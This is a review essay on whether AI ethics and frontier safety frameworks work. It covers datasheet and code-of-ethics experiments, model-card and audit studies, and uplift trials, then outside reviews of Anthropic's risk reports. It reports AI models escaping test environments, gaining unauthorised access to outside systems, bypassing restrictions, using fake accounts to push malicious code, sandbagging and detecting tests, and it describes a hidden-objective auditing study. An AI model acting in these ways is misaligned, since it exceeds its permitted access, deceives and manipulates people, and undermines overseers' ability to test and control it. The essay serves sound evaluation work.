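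### A first step or a substitute

One view is that adoption is a necessary first step, because a framework can't change a company that ignores it and people need time to learn new work. Wright and colleagues criticize the New York law but take roughly this position on it. They think it is most likely to help by making employers measure their results, discuss what their tools do and ask whether they need those tools. The interviews by Ahlawat and colleagues also offer some support, since staff with a formal place in the release process had more bargaining power than those who had to persuade each project team to include them.

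Deng and colleagues take the opposing view. They warn of *symbolic compliance*, in which a company sets up committees and procedures that satisfy a regulator but don't change its products. They cite Edelman's research on American employers, who responded to anti-discrimination law by creating personnel offices and formal procedures. Courts came to treat these as evidence of good faith, even where the underlying practices had not changed. Waldman later described a similar pattern in how technology companies handle privacy.

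Empty procedures, such as writing documents that nobody reads, can also take engineers' time away from useful work such as testing the product. Seven of the eight participants in the start-up workshop agreed that governance requirements compete with product quality improvements for time and resources.

Both views can be right about different companies. No framework works without adoption, but calling adoption a "first step" implies that further steps usually follow, and there is little evidence on whether they do. Among the studies described here, Vaast's interviews, conducted three years apart, come closest to providing it, but they concern how practitioners see AI ethics rather than what their companies release. The evidence for substitution is also incomplete, because the best-documented cases come from employment and privacy law. For now, it is reasonable to treat adoption as a chance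 for a framework to work, and to give the company no credit for safety until other evidence shows that the framework worked.

A researcher could use company release records to follow a group of adopters for several years and measure the share of products that an ethics review changed, delayed or stopped. If that share fell to nearly zero, the reviews might have become a formality, or product teams might have started fixing problems before the review. Ahlawat and colleagues found that teams expecting a review had to think about potential harms in advance. To tell the two explanations apart, a company could run a seeded-fault test, in which it deliberately puts a fault in a product and checks whether anyone stops it.

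## Experiments and pilots that tested frameworks or their parts

Some researchers have tested whether a framework changes what people do, rather than only asking companies what they adopted. Most of these tests measure a small step, such as whether an engineer notices a problem or how often users download a model. The results are mixed, and the samples are usually too small to distinguish a modest benefit from none. The best evidence of a change in real products comes from a public audit of face-analysis software. None of the studies described here measured harm to people.

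### Noticing a problem

Datasheets are supposed to help engineers recognise unsuitable data. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether they do with 23 people who worked with machine learning or were studying it. Each had about 25 minutes to plan a system for a fictional jewellery chain that wanted its cameras to recognise repeat thieves and spot suspicious behaviour. They had 171 photographs of faces to consider as training data. Boyd had deliberately picked mostly white and male faces, so a system trained on them would probably work worse for other people.

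Boyd randomly gave 11 participants a datasheet with the photographs, while the other 12 got only the photographs. All of them talked aloud as they worked, and an interview followed. Seven of the 11 with a datasheet raised an ethical issue while they worked, compared with four of the 12 without one. Four of the seven in the datasheet group raised their first issue while reading the datasheet.

That is encouraging, but chance could easily produce a gap this large between such small groups. An exact test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.22.

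The interviews suggest that a simpler prompt might also work. Eight people without a datasheet raised no issues while working, but all eight named one in the interview, five of them only after Boyd asked directly about ethical or legal problems. They evidently knew enough to see the problem but hadn't thought it was part of the task. A larger trial could include a third group that gets only that question, to test whether the datasheet adds anything.

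Boyd's datasheet was also better than most. It said that the photographs were mainly from white men and that the people in them might not have agreed to their use. Rondina and colleagues checked the documentation of popular datasets and found that it was rarely so frank. Boyd therefore tested how well a good datasheet works when no deadline or manager discourages people from reading it. The sessions took place in July 2020, during protests over the killing of George Floyd, when participants may already have been thinking about racial bias and policing.

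The study also provides a little evidence about the next step. Four participants considered looking for a different dataset, and all four had a datasheet. Datasheets are meant to inform this kind of decision, although participants in the experiment gave up nothing by considering it.

### Deciding what to do

The ACM, the professional society for computing, says its code of ethics is meant to be a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested that claim on 63 students and 105 professional developers. The code covers software in general rather than AI, but it resembles the statements of principle in many AI frameworks.

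Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the rest only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas, most of them based on questions programmers had posted online, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

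The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any of the 11 dilemmas, among either students or professionals. This did not change when they excluded the two students who had neither opened the full code nor stayed on the background page for 30 seconds.

One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to pollute less whenever they detected an emissions test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics (43 per cent) said they would write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't (38 per cent). The code didn't produce a large improvement, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 13 percentage points lower with the code to about 24 points higher. The study could easily have missed a worthwhile effect, such as the code keeping one developer in ten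 from writing the software.

The comparison was also demanding, because the control group had heard that ethics mattered at the company. The experiment therefore tests what the text of the code adds to that message, not what would happen at a company that never mentions ethics. Participants also reported only what they would do, which is easier than refusing an actual manager. McNamara and colleagues note that several similar experiments in other fields found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found no effect.

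Knowledge of the real scandal had a clearer association with people's choices. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen case would have written the software, compared with 12 of the other 44 who would. McNamara and colleagues suggest that news stories might influence developers more than codes do. The idea is worth testing in a trial, but this study did not assign students to learn about the case, and students who follow such news may be more careful anyway.

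### Choosing a model

A field experiment on model cards measured what users of a real platform did, which avoids the problem of hypothetical answers. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) chose 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had either no model card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each. The team then compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with downloads of 92 similar models whose documentation they left alone.

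They uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart, and got two different results:

- In the first batch, of 26 models, weekly downloads rose by 2.2 per cent, against 2.4 per cent for the comparison models.
- In the second batch, of 16 models, they rose by 29.0 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 10.6 to 47.5 per cent, while the comparison models showed no significant change.

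Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving, on 24 November 2022, fell within three weeks of both uploads, and the holiday would also have affected the comparison models. With so few models, a burst of interest in two or three of them could explain the second batch's rise. Better cards may increase downloads, but probably not reliably.

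Even a reliable increase in downloads would be weak evidence of improved safety. A model card is supposed to warn people when a model doesn't suit their purpose, so an effective card could reduce downloads. Downloads might rise because more people with suitable uses had found the model, or because a professional-looking page had attracted people whose purposes it didn't suit. To tell which, researchers would have to find out what people did with the model after downloading it.

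The new cards were also unusually long, averaging about 600 words compared with 191 for the platform as a whole. Only 17.4 per cent of the platform's 32,111 cards had a section on limitations. As in Boyd's experiment, the researchers tested much better documents than users would normally see.

### Changing a research plan

Readers can ignore codes, datasheets and model cards. Stanford University tried a mandatory approach, making an ethics review a condition of receiving grants from one of its AI institutes. Applicants described the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. A panel of academics from several fields then commented and could ask for changes.

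*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) reports on a review panel's first year, in which it reviewed six large grant proposals and 35 small ones. The panel asked the researchers on all six large projects and ten of the small ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported every proposal. In one case, the panel worried that an AI tutor might replace teachers, and the researchers committed to designing it for classrooms with a teacher present.

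The main result is that 58 per cent of respondents to a survey of the small projects said the review had influenced their project's design. Researchers from only 23 of the 35 projects replied. If the review influenced none of the other 12, the true share would be just under 40 per cent.

The interviews suggest a smaller effect than the survey. Of 16 researchers, four could name something concrete they had changed, including one who was considering rebuilding the project around privacy. Six others were too early in their projects to name a change but expected the review to affect their work. Five reported no change, and one said the advice had come too late because the team had already collected its data. Four in 16 is probably the more useful figure, because a concrete example is better evidence than general agreement that a review was influential, though some of the six may have made changes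 later.

Nobody knows what the researchers would have done without the review. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of participants' earlier attitudes, and that a few people had applied to the programme because it included an ethics review. On 26 of the 35 small projects, the panel raised issues missing from the applicants' own statements. This is good evidence that the panel contributed something, although a colleague might have raised many of the same issues in an hour.

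A university could test the panel against review by a single colleague by randomly assigning half of its low-risk proposals to each. Independent readers who didn't know which proposals had gone to the panel could then compare the final research plans. A year or two later, someone would also have to check whether the researchers had kept their promises.

### Changing a product

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) is the only study here that measured commercial AI products before and after an intervention, in this case an earlier audit of gender classifiers. In that audit, Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii on photographs of politicians and published the error rates with the companies' names. *Actionable Auditing* repeated the test in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos.

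All three companies named in the audit released new versions within seven months. Their error rates on darker-skinned women, the group they had done worst on, fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 points. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5 per cent.

Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit did not name, are a weak control group for the effect of naming companies, because Raji and Buolamwini give no error rates for them from the time of that audit. Their products could have been improving, standing still or getting worse. With only five companies, any one firm's ordinary release schedule could also affect the result.

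Still, the audit probably helped, though the improvements could be a coincidence. The products improved most for the group the audit had focused on, and all three companies acted within months. Microsoft described changes to its training data and testing in a post after the audit.

Publishing an audit's results may matter as much as measuring the fault. Employers in New York could pay for an audit of a hiring tool and then keep a bad result private. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii could not keep their results private, because outsiders had done the testing and controlled publication. The study therefore supports audits in which independent testers measure a specific fault and publish it with the company's name. It is weaker evidence for audits in which the company picks the auditor and receives a confidential report.

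The companies' systems may also have improved more on the test than in real use, since the second audit used the same photographs as the first. Lower error rates also don't always reduce harm. Bernstein and colleagues point out that an authoritarian state could use a perfectly unbiased face-recognition system to track down dissidents.

### A typical pilot

Pilots, in which a framework's designers try it on a few cases and ask people what they think, are far more common than any of these comparisons. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) reports a careful one. Kuehnert also led the review that found no validation for almost two-thirds of responsible-AI tools, and the 2026 paper includes evidence of usability and effectiveness among its design requirements.

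Their framework is for outside experts who assess an AI system and how an organisation built it. The experts interview everyone from executives to users, collect data and code, and grade each stage of the work on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". They then recommend improvements in a report.

Two of the researchers tried the framework on two real systems. One was a tool that labelled business documents at a large private company, where they interviewed four employees. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed seven people there. They also gave six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance a ten-minute presentation and asked how sound, usable and effective the framework seemed. Kim and colleagues report early evidence that the framework is usable in different organisations and effective at identifying problems with particular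 systems.

That evidence concerns an early step in the chain, whether applying the framework turns up problems. The researchers had also used the first system to develop the framework and its interview questions, so only the second came close to being an independent test. The company had already shut the first system down, so no recommendation could improve it. The experts had seen a presentation but never used the framework, so they could only predict its effect. The framework calls for interviews with affected communities, but none of the 11 people was interviewed as a member of one, for example as a housing applicant.

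The biggest gap is the lack of a comparison. A competent assessor might have found the same problems without the framework, and Kim and colleagues accept that one-off assessments may turn up similar issues. They see consistency between assessments as the advantage of a standard method. That claim is reasonable, and they could test it with a small study. Two teams would assess a system with the framework, and two others would assess the same system without it. The researchers could then compare how far each pair agreed and what each team missed.

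Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a real test of effectiveness would require much more than their pilot. They describe a randomised study lasting several years, in which assessors find problems, help the organisation fix them and return to see whether the system improved more than it would have under another approach. They call this work important but leave it outside the scope of the paper. That is fair for a first trial of a prototype, and their account is more candid than most pilot reports. But a buyer may read "early evidence of effectiveness" without asking what the evidence was.

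### Audits of models with planted faults

Frontier safety frameworks often rely on evaluators to recognise a dangerous model, and researchers can check that part on its own with a seeded-fault test.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether investigators could find a language model's hidden goal. They trained the model to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in training would reward, even when users wouldn't want it. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams who didn't know the goal then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its internal workings and training data found the goal. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

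The result matters for frameworks that commit companies to outside testing, because companies often give outsiders only the limited access that the fourth team had. But it is only suggestive. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would still be a one-in-four chance that the team with the least access would be the one to fail. The exercise also used a single model that had a fault, so it couldn't show how often the same auditors would report a fault in a harmless model. It also didn't test whether a company would give outsiders the access the successful teams had a week before a launch.

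### Human uplift trials

Frontier safety frameworks also depend on measuring what a model enables people to do. A model might cross a threshold, for example, if it gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. In a *human uplift trial*, researchers randomly give some people access to an AI system, ask everyone to attempt the same task, and compare the results. If 30 per cent succeed with the model and 10 per cent without it, the uplift is 20 percentage points.

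For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running human uplift studies. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomised trials comparing people with and without access to a language model. Six studies concerned biology, and seven tried to assess worst-case misuse by an attacker. This is a lot of randomised research in a short time compared with the number of experiments on responsible-AI tools, and it shows that AI safety researchers can run trials when there is demand for the results.

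Like other tests of models, these trials don't validate the framework itself, but they can show whether a threshold makes sense. One problem is the choice of baseline. Suppose 10 per cent of novices complete a task with a search engine, 25 per cent with last year's model and 30 per cent with a new one. The new model's uplift is 20 percentage points over the search engine but only 5 over last year's model. A company that always compared its latest model with the one before could pass its own test every year while the total uplift kept growing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that many thresholds don't specify whether the comparison group has AI help.

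Sample size is another difficulty. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. If 10 per cent of people would succeed without the model, a trial of the median size, with 55 people in each group, could reliably detect only a rise to about 31 per cent or more. Detecting a rise to 20 per cent would take nearly 400 people in total. Doubling the share of novices who succeed would be alarming for a catastrophic risk, so a null result from a median-sized trial isn't much reassurance.

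The experts also worried about time. One said that studies measure how well people use an AI system now, while a safety decision depends on how well they will use it a few years after its release. Research teams didn't expect to publish three of the 16 studies, for commercial or security reasons, so outsiders can't always check how the teams dealt with such problems.

The same method could test a framework's safeguards more directly. Researchers could give one group a model with the required safeguards and another group the same model without them. If the safeguards cut the uplift from 20 points to two, that would be evidence that they work, at least against attackers no more skilled than the participants. The experiment would not show whether the company would apply the safeguards on time.

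### What the positive and null results share

The studies of whole frameworks and tools differ most in what the researchers compared and what they measured.

| Study | Compared with | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd | random group without a datasheet | engineers noticing a problem | 7 of 11 against 4 of 12 |
| McNamara and colleagues | random group told only that ethics mattered | intended decisions | no detectable difference |
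| Liang and colleagues | similar models without new cards | downloads | a rise in one batch of two |
| Bernstein and colleagues | nothing | researchers' reports of changed plans | 58 per cent reported influence |
| Raji and Buolamwini | two unnamed companies, with no earlier measurement | error rates of products | large falls at named companies |
| Kim and colleagues | nothing | problems found, and experts' opinions | favourable |

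The designers of Stanford's review and of the third-party assurance framework evaluated their own work without a comparison group, and both teams reached favourable conclusions. The three studies that had a control group and could measure a change produced one null result, one mixed result and one difference that chance could explain. Six studies of six different things can't establish a rule, but the pattern is a reason to discount favourable pilots. Some of the benefit they report would probably disappear if they were repeated with a comparison group.

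The null result on the ACM code is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the study could have missed a benefit large enough to matter. Boyd's study could likewise have produced its apparent benefit by chance. The two findings are compatible with each other and with the possibility that both documents help a little.

If the differences between the results are real, one possible explanation is that people may find it easier to act on a particular fault than on a general principle. The ACM code gives general advice, and professionals who read it were about as willing to write cheating software as those who didn't. Boyd's datasheet described a flaw in the data on the engineer's screen, and the face-analysis audit gave a named company the error rate of its own product.

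Another possible explanation is that the companies in the audit faced public embarrassment and the Stanford researchers needed their grants, whereas participants who ignored the ACM code faced no consequences. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give some teams a general code and others a note about a specific fault, and tell half of each group that an outsider would publish the results.

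## What outside reviews of frontier developers' frameworks have found

Anthropic is the best-documented frontier developer, and outside reviewers agree that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. For the risk of a model acting against its developer's wishes, they based this judgment mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the company's safeguards. Reviewers have also found poor arguments in Anthropic's risk reports, and the company has disclosed lapses in its practice. None of these reviews measured how much a frontier safety framework reduces risk.

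### From threshold to decision

A frontier safety framework works as a set of if-then rules. The developer names a danger, such as help with biological weapons, and sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would seriously add to that danger. Staff then test each new model. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must put specified safeguards in place, or delay the release or pause development if they aren't ready. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), an early proposal for grading these policies, also calls for a framework to explain how the company will ensure it follows its own rules.

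The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A cautious threshold should work this way, requiring safeguards when a company can't show that a model is safe, even if it hasn't shown that the model is dangerous.

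A high score for a policy's text doesn't show that the developer follows the policy, or that following it reduces risk. A developer could ignore a strict policy or fully follow a weak one. It could also follow a strict policy and still remove little risk, if its tests miss dangerous abilities or people can easily get around its safeguards.

### The written policies

When the grading rubric appeared in 2024, only four companies had published a framework. The rubric has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 narrower indicators. One criterion, credibility, is how likely the framework is to keep risks acceptable if the company follows it. A grader looks for a clear causal explanation, experiments or case studies that support it, and agreement among experts.

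A framework with a high grade for credibility would therefore have some validation. But the rubric's creators expected that scientific evidence for such new policies would often not exist yet. Graders must then rely on expert opinion, which the rubric treats as a weaker indicator because experts may be biased.

The paper leaves others to grade the frameworks through surveys, expert workshops or audits with access to confidential information. It gives the seven criteria equal weight, though it acknowledges that they are unlikely to be equally important. If a grader averaged the grades, a framework with an A on every criterion except credibility would still get a high mark.

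Some earlier reviewers compared companies' policies with lists of recommended practices. According to the rubric paper, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues checked company statements against 42 practices proposed by the British government. This shows how closely a policy matches official advice, but the advice itself may be untested.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote a more hostile review, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, for a series run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, but the views in the review are the authors' own. They read the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards, or how to estimate that risk.

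The reviewers also objected that developers treat a model's test score as its true ability. The score is only a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get better results from the model, and a capable model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that one new model in ten has a dangerous ability, and that a developer's tests catch 80 per cent of those models and raise no false alarms. About 2 per cent of the models that pass (0.02 ÷ 0.92) are then dangerous. Now suppose that half of the models the tests would have caught recognise the test and hide the ability. The tests then catch only 40 per cent of the dangerous models, and about 6 per cent of the models that pass (0.06 ÷ 0.96) are dangerous. A rule that clears every model below the threshold does not distinguish between the two situations.

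Developers could reply that any figure they published would be a guess. Collman and colleagues accept this, but argue that once a guess is published, other people can criticise it and the company can update it. They are right, because a published number can be tested, although it doesn't in itself make a framework safer. If a developer estimated that its tests miss one dangerous ability in 20, outsiders could check the figure with a seeded-fault test.

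The criticism is also partly out of date. The OpenAI policy the reviewers read was from December 2023, and Anthropic has since rewritten its own policy and begun publishing regular risk reports. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic lists among the limitations of its misalignment assessment that models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes and may recognise tests more often than it believes. It therefore acknowledges the possibility of false negatives, at least for misalignment.

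Another problem is that Anthropic's rewrites of its policy can remove earlier commitments. Collman and colleagues noticed that the company had dropped a commitment to plan its finances for a possible pause in development. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of the policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility.

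Some flexibility is reasonable, because the company had little evidence to guide it when it wrote its early thresholds. But a promise is hard to test if a company can withdraw it when it becomes expensive to keep. Between its two risk reports of 2026, Anthropic also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Either change could be an improvement, but to judge that, an outsider would need to know whether any model then in development would have crossed the old threshold.

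### Lapses that Anthropic disclosed

Reading a policy can't reveal whether staff follow it, so most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's compliance comes from the company. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary on the company's 186-page report, highlights an eleven-month gap in one of the classifiers that screen for dangerous content. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and finding it led the company to revise its assessment of chemical and biological risk for the worse. Someone grading the policy during those months could not have known about the gap.

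Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, another commentary on the same document, lists other disclosures. In one case, AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. In another, a production training run directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. Such lapses weaken the safeguards on which the company's risk assessment depends, even when they don't break a written rule.

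The most serious incidents happened during safety testing. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Anthropic then searched its own records. On 30 July, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

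The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. As is standard in such tests, they were also running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the incidents are poor evidence about how well those safeguards work in released products. They are better evidence about the testing, because the tests that a framework relies on to find danger created danger in these cases.

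Anthropic's explanation changed. Calvin complained that the company had sent Congress a letter, which it later walked back, blaming the misconfiguration and playing down misaligned goals. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both poor operational security and the models' behaviour, describing the models as prone to motivated reasoning and willing to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

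The first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did in each test), had also missed an incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found an overlooked set of transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and reviews developers' claims about risk. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other incident as severe.

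Preparing for METR's review exposed a failure before METR had read the transcripts, which is good evidence that outside scrutiny can help. The case also shows that internal checks can miss incidents, since Anthropic had strong reason to search carefully in July and still missed one of the four it now knows about.

Anthropic disclosed further cases in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and bypassed restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

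These disclosures can't be used to calculate a compliance rate, because outsiders don't know how many times staff followed the rules. They are also a bad basis for ranking companies, because Anthropic's long list of lapses partly reflects how hard it looked for them.

### Low risk, and the reasons for it

Anthropic's August report rated the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, as "low". The February rating had been "very low", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The case for the new rating combines the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

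In October, METR published its assessment of that case, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the safeguards or the way Anthropic had trained the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

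The reason for a low risk rating matters because capability changes faster than the other factors that determine risk. As a rough model, the risk is the chance that an AI system can cause a catastrophe, multiplied by the chance that it would try and the chance that the safeguards fail. With invented values of 1, 20 and 50 per cent, the risk is 0.1 per cent. Without safeguards it would be 0.2 per cent, which many people would also call low. If the next model is 50 per cent likely to be capable enough and the other values stay the same, the risk rises to 5 per cent with the safeguards and 10 per cent without them. The earlier model's low rating would have been almost no evidence of whether the safeguards were good.

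METR had found a similar gap between conclusion and evidence in Anthropic's February report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In its May review, METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion, but it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence Anthropic presented.

That evidence included a survey of how people used the model. METR criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. An evaluator who checked only whether the February rating was right would have missed the weaknesses in Anthropic's argument for it.

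METR also objected that the February argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. This possibility soon became the main issue. SiliconANGLE describes the threshold in the August report as a doubling of the pace of progress from before AI began to accelerate it. Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold, though with less confidence than before. Its best tests had also become too easy for the models and no longer measured improvement well.

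By November, METR had much more access and reached a different view. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. It also found that the August report had understated the acceleration. A companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of help from AI.

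This episode is more informative about the framework than the low risk rating is, because every later step depends on the company noticing when a model reaches a threshold, and in July it may have failed to notice. If so, the failure seems to have done no harm, but the same failure could be harmful with a more dangerous model.

Bengio and colleagues consider the effectiveness of frontier frameworks uncertain, partly because evidence about AI risks emerges slowly while the models improve quickly. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. Testing before release has also become less reliable, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

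During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the model Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic both found it the most aggressive model tested. The two disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested.

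If training explains the improvement, Anthropic has made its models safer, but if they behaved better because they were aware of being tested, the test has stopped working and they may be no safer than before. METR (2026) raised the same concern in its review of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Opus 4.6, disagreeing with the company mainly over how much a model's awareness of being tested weakened the evidence of its good behaviour.

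### Access, redaction and independence

The terms of METR's access, which limit what its reviewers can judge, have varied. The October review of misalignment was fairly light. Its three contributors worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

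Access has since improved. Akinai Kanehiro (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reported that six METR staff can now use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk team. They also have company hardware and office space, and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

Anthropic can still redact confidential information. In the November study of research acceleration, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this information could accelerate other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

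The redactions matter more because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers could reasonably take METR's word for a plain fact, such as the date of a test, but they cannot tell whether they would have agreed with its interpretation of ambiguous evidence without seeing that evidence.

Redactions can also make readers too confident in a developer's safeguards. After seeing examples redacted from the public version of the August risk report, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

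Some reviews lose less information. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. Competitors would presumably gain more from evidence about how fast a company is improving its models than from evidence about how it supervises its agents.

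In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outsiders should be able to judge the evaluators too, which they can't do if an evaluator publishes only a verdict. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the OpenAI incident, also thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims because the claims are too vague to verify or disprove. She thinks investigators should put more effort into producing new evidence. In November, for example, METR checked Anthropic's argument and also made its own estimate of the acceleration.

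Gyges (2026) argues more bluntly in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent enough to be a check at all, saying that it has too few staff, close personal ties to the industry, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

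The ties are a good reason to want several reviewers. But METR has published findings that embarrass Anthropic, such as the miscounted survey answer and the understated acceleration, which a reviewer under Anthropic's control would have been tempted to leave out. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank, unlike an AI developer, can't remove its supervisors. METR also can't stop Anthropic from releasing a model, even after reporting that the model has probably crossed a threshold.

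### What would have happened without the framework

An outside review can find a faulty argument, an unmonitored system or a missed threshold. But a reviewer would also have to know what the company would have done without the framework to credit it with a good outcome.

Anthropic can point to costly decisions of the kind a framework should produce. In the reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei says the company built strong biological safeguards because it had seen worrying results in human uplift trials and had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models. He also cites a delay to the release of Mythos. But a company that saw people trying to build biological weapons with its product would probably add safeguards even without a published policy.

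The slowdowns of 2026 are similarly hard to attribute to the frameworks. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, after the summer's incidents. The companies have different frameworks but took a similar step at about the same time, which suggests that the incidents prompted it. Their frameworks may still have made it easier, for example by giving safety staff the authority to propose a slowdown.

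A developer could make it easier to tell whether its tests affect its decisions by recording its plans before it tests a model. Suppose the managers wrote down a launch date and a list of safeguards, then postponed the launch by two months after the model scored high on a dangerous-capability test. That would be fairly strong evidence that the test changed their decision. If they kept to their plan after every test, whatever the score, the tests would probably be a formality.

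Even a delayed launch wouldn't show that the risk had fallen. Reviewers would still have to test whether the added safeguards worked and check what the company did with the model during the delay. When Anthropic published its August report, its staff were already heavily using an unreleased model, so a risk that arises inside the company can grow while the public launch is delayed.

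## What testing showed about older safety frameworks

Researchers have tested safety frameworks in hospitals, factories and chemical plants by measuring deaths, injuries and pollution, so such frameworks can be evaluated. The results are mixed. A surgical checklist seems to help when teams actually use it, but Ontario hospitals introduced it quickly under government pressure and saw no clear benefit. Two large studies of a workplace safety standard produced conflicting results. The chemical industry's voluntary programme may have reduced accidents but did not reduce pollution. Safety cases have been used for decades, but there is little direct evidence that they prevent accidents.

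### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items. The surgical team goes through them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Most are simple, such as confirming the patient's identity, giving antibiotics in the hour before surgery and counting the sponges afterwards.

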